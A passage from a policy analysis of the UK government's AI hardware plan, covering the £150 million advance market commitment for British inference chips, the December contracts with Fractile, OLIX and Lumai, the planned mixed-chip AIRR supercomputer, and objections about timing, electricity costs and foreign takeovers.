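The government puts the whole plan at over £1.1 billion, which matches the sum of £750 million for a supercomputer (including both chip purchases), £150 million for the venture fund, £120 million for innovation, £80 million for skills and £18 million for hardware security. The supercomputer therefore accounts for two thirds of the money, and the lab's original £20 million was less than 2 per cent of the total.

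A company can win an order without going through the lab, and a good result there does not guarantee one. The closest link between the lab and an order is the Sovereign AI Fund, the state's venture investor. The government wants the fund to work with the lab to validate new technology and prepare it for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that researchers, small companies and public bodies use for free.

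### How the Advance Market Commitment works

In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product that is not yet on the market if it meets an agreed specification. The British government modelled its promise to chip companies on its purchases of COVID vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the first COVID vaccines, a new inference chip has to compete with established products from NVIDIA.

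Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, set out the original terms in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025). The government would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers, to help British companies find early customers, but it would buy a company's chips only after they met a performance benchmark. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) described the intended sellers as promising start-ups that struggle to get going without investment.

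By June the budget was £150 million and the eligibility rule was less clear. The UK government then promised to buy from companies whose hardware "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". Raconteur pointed out that ministers wanted British chips but did not guarantee that the money would go to British firms. The three eventual winners were all British.

The government does not appear to have published the benchmark. "Outperforms" could refer to speed per user, total output, energy or cost, and a chip can be better on one of these but worse on another. Lumai's optical server, for instance, might pass a test of energy use in prefill but fail a test of speed in decode.

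If payment depends entirely on the benchmark, the company bears the risk that its technology will not work. Suppose a start-up wins a £50 million order. It has to spend £15 million to finish the chip and another £30 million to manufacture the machines. If the chip passes, the company makes £5 million. If it fails before manufacturing starts, the company loses £15 million. With a probability p of passing, the order pays for itself on average only if

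5p > 15(1 − p), or p > 75 per cent.

Few unproven chips are that likely to succeed. Such an order is therefore worth taking mainly because other customers may follow or because a signed contract makes it easier to raise money.

The government risks having to buy a chip that meets a specification agreed in 2026 but is poor value by the time it arrives. Taxpayers would also carry part of the development risk if the contracts include advances or payments for intermediate milestones. The government has apparently not published these terms either.

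### The December contracts and the Lumai award

On 6 December ministers awarded Fractile, OLIX and Lumai contracts worth £146.8 million, nearly 98 per cent of the £150 million budget. The split is not public, but an equal one would give each company about £49 million. The government expects the three to create 450 jobs, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The state also owns shares in two of the companies through the Sovereign AI Fund, which invested in OLIX in August and in Fractile in November. If either company's chip failed, the government could lose money on those shares as well as a supplier.

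Fractile and OLIX are not among the lab's named partners, so a lab test cannot have been a condition for them. Lumai's case is less clear, because its contract came 33 days after the announcement that the lab would deploy Lumai's Iris servers.

The dates make it very unlikely that a test of an installed rack influenced the award. DSIT had planned to award the contracts in the summer, so the companies presumably submitted their bids before November. Lumai had welcomed the commitment a year before the contract, in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025). In the November announcement carried by Photonics Online, ARIA's David Lewis described the lab as a means "to test that potential openly and independently", which suggests the main test was still to come.

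The buyers may have seen some less formal evidence. The department could have seen the evaluation in which ARIA judged Lumai's platform the most mature. The Cabinet Office said the lab was already running real workloads on British hardware, and if that hardware was Iris, CommonAI may also have had early measurements. But there is no public evidence that a lab result informed the decision.

DSIT expects the first machines to go live in early 2028, so CommonAI has about a year to test Iris at the lab on a range of models and prompts. If the contract allows it, the government could use the results when it decides whether Lumai has met the specification. Otherwise, a poor result would come after the government had committed to buying.

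### The mixed-chip supercomputer

The three companies' hardware is for a new £750 million AIRR supercomputer. DSIT plans to build it around a "spine" of general-purpose AI hardware from an established supplier, and to add modules of specialised inference chips and software that divides work among them. The first phase needs up to 10 MW, and the complete system, due in the financial year 2029–30, needs 20 to 30 MW.

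The budget has three parts:

- **£150 million** for the Advance Market Commitment, whose chips belong to the first phase.
- **£250 million** for more specialised hardware in the second phase.
- **£350 million** for the established hardware, the data centre and its infrastructure.

More than half of the money is therefore for specialised chips, some of which are still being developed. The spine means researchers would still have a working computer if one of these chips performed poorly. Buying in two rounds also lets the government learn from the first before it spends the larger sum, provided it measures how the first chips perform.

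The schedule is tight. If "early 2028" means March, the December contracts leave the suppliers 15 months to finish, manufacture, deliver and install their machines. That is less than a new chip usually takes, although all three companies started well before they had an order. DSIT was also still looking for a host in August. CommonAI could save the chosen host a lot of work debugging the new hardware, and any software it writes to run vLLM on Iris in the lab should also be useful on the supercomputer.

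### Smaller routes into government

The government is also trying to make small research contracts easier to win. Long forms, tight deadlines and requirements designed around established suppliers have kept start-ups out, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). Its R&D Procurement Scheme pays companies to solve a problem that a public body has set, and the body then tests the solution in use. The scheme's budget, initially up to £100 million according to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*, had grown to £180 million by the first awards in December.

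*Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026) reports that companies in the scheme keep the intellectual property they create. Arondite, one of the first two winners, works on defence software. The other, Doubleword, will receive £2 million over 18 months to give government access to open models running on British computers. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

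ARIA says the lab has partnered with this scheme to support more efficient AI computing. It has not said whether a lab partner gets any advantage in the competition, or whether CommonAI will test the winners' products. A £2 million contract would not buy one commercial rack in the worked example, so the scheme suits software and small prototypes better than complete systems.

Doubleword's earlier work also shows how software can raise the standard that new chips have to meet. In 2026 Doubleword made inference on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, three times as efficient without new chips or extra power. A new chip twice as efficient as Isambard-AI was before that work would now be a third less efficient than Isambard-AI, unless the same software also made the new chip more efficient.

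The AIRR Foundry is closer to the lab's own work. It will be a specialist supercomputer at Durham University where British companies can demonstrate their hardware on real AI workloads to potential customers and investors. The Cabinet Office does not explain how the Foundry differs from the lab. The two would be most useful if CommonAI found and fixed problems in a first rack and Durham then showed the improved version to buyers.

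The two facilities should at least measure performance in the same way. Otherwise a company could test its hardware at both and advertise only the better result. The facilities could also share software and commercial baselines, since £9.8 million would pay for only three of the £3 million racks, with little left for staff and electricity.

### What a commercial buyer would still need

The government wants the lab to show new hardware to hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and leading AI developers. Good test results could persuade one of these companies to try a rack. Before ordering hundreds, the company would need to know that the start-up selling them could manufacture them on time, supply spare parts, keep the software up to date and stay in business for at least four years.

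Public orders would provide some of this evidence, because a supplier that has delivered dozens of machines to AIRR will have dealt with faulty boards and late components. These orders are weaker evidence of demand, because AIRR's users do not pay. Heavy use of a new chip there would not prove that anyone would choose it at its full cost.

The plan includes two other possible routes to larger customers. The multibillion-pound National Cloud Infrastructure Programme is meant to let British hardware companies supply public cloud services. UK Export Finance, which backs British exporters, is exploring ways to finance data-centre equipment, although a lender would probably want to see the hardware working first.

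Some operators are already willing to try alternatives to GPUs. In June, the Scottish company Argyll Data Development opened a cloud service for inference on SambaNova's chips. Capacity reports that it was the first service of its kind hosted entirely in the UK. Argyll calls the service "sovereign" because customers' data stays under British jurisdiction, but the chips are American. A British start-up therefore cannot assume that customers who want a British service will insist on British chips.

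### What followed from Argonne's tests

SambaNova's machines are also in Argonne's AI Testbed, which is older than the British lab. Argonne installed the first computer from Cerebras in 2019 and opened the testbed to outside scientists in 2022.

The work produced useful science. In 2022 a team led by Argonne scientists won a special Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for models of how the COVID virus evolves, some of which they trained on Cerebras hardware. Argonne's researchers also published *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024), which compared language models on GPUs and on other accelerators, including SambaNova's. Outsiders could therefore learn from the tests without access to the machines.

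Argonne later added newer SambaNova hardware for inference but placed its largest orders with other suppliers. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice and Equinox, two Argonne supercomputers with a combined 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs.

The companies in the testbed had different fortunes. In January 2026, Cerebras won a contract from OpenAI worth more than $10 billion. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Graphcore, a chip company from Bristol, in 2024. Argonne's tests may have helped some of them improve their products or find customers, but that effect would be hard to separate from the boom in demand for AI.

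The British government has reserved £400 million for specialised chips, so a successful company has a much clearer route to an order than companies had at Argonne, which had no large budget reserved for the machines that did well. But the government has already committed more than a third of that sum, although the lab has not yet published a result.

### The case for buying British hardware

A few foreign companies supply most of the world's AI chips, so a domestic supplier would give British users an alternative in a shortage or an export ban. The government is also well placed to be the first customer, because it can accept a slower or less reliable machine for research than a bank could for its daily business. Joost Verbek of Oriole, which stands to gain from government purchases, told Raconteur that the important change was the government becoming a customer as well as an investor.

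However, a British-designed chip would not make the country self-sufficient. The government acknowledges that the most advanced chip factories are in a few places abroad, so a disruption there could stop deliveries of both British-designed and American-designed chips. Domestic design helps more if a foreign government restricts sales of its companies' products, or if existing suppliers neglect the kind of chip British users need.

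The promised economic gains are also uncertain, and are better understood as an ambition than a forecast. The government calculates that 5 per cent of a trillion-dollar market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion (about £38 billion) a year. But a study it commissioned forecasts revenue of £14 billion in 2030 for the entire British semiconductor industry, or £17 billion if growth is high. The plan also gives a trillion dollars as the size of the whole global semiconductor industry, of which AI chips are only a part.

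### Objections and replies

The £146.8 million in contracts is large for its recipients but small compared with private pledges. AMD has pledged up to £2 billion for AI in the UK and Nebius £1.7 billion, while the contract money would buy about 49 commercial racks at the price in the worked example. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, conceded that the original £100 million "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the United States and China, but argued that Britain could lead in particular areas. An equal share of the contracts would be worth 30 per cent of Fractile's latest funding round. That could carry a company as far as a first product, but the contracts could not support an industry without commercial orders to follow.

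The timetable is a more serious weakness. If commercial costs keep falling threefold a year, they will fall about fourfold in the 15 months before the first phase opens. A chip twice as cost-effective as the best in December 2026 would be half as cost-effective as the best in March 2028. Europe is moving faster with established technology. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, awarded a €387.8 million contract for the LUMI-AI supercomputer (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). It will open in Finland in 2027 with AMD accelerators (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*).

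DSIT's reply is the phased design, which leaves the choice of later chips open. That protects the £250 million better than the £150 million already committed. The government could have required each chip to beat the best commercial product on the day of delivery, but the promise would then have reassured investors much less, because nobody knows what NVIDIA will sell in 2028.

Electricity will add a good deal to the cost. A 30 MW system running at full power all year would use £54 million of electricity at the 20.5p per kilowatt-hour implied by Kao Data's research, compared with £13 million at the American price. Over four years the British bill would be about £215 million, more than the whole Advance Market Commitment. DSIT has asked possible hosts about discounts and long-term contracts, which could reduce the bill.

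Supporters can answer that expensive power is a reason to buy efficient chips. This is a good argument for using them in the UK, but the saving is worth much less to an American customer, as in the earlier payback example.

Foreign companies may also buy successful British firms, as happened with Graphcore. Raconteur notes that several prominent British semiconductor companies already have foreign owners. SoftBank owns most of Arm, the British chip designer that the government presents as a model of success. In reply, a department spokesperson told Raconteur that the plan supports British firms from invention through to growth and concentrates on the most important technologies. The Playground fund and the Sovereign AI Fund may help British firms grow without selling early.

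A foreign owner can keep the engineers and jobs in Britain, as SoftBank has largely done with Arm. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block takeovers of companies that make sensitive computing hardware, or set conditions on them. But blocking a sale does not give a company the money it needs to expand, and investors may pay less for shares that they cannot sell freely. When the government buys machines, it could require any new owner of the company to keep supplying and supporting them, which would protect AIRR's users.
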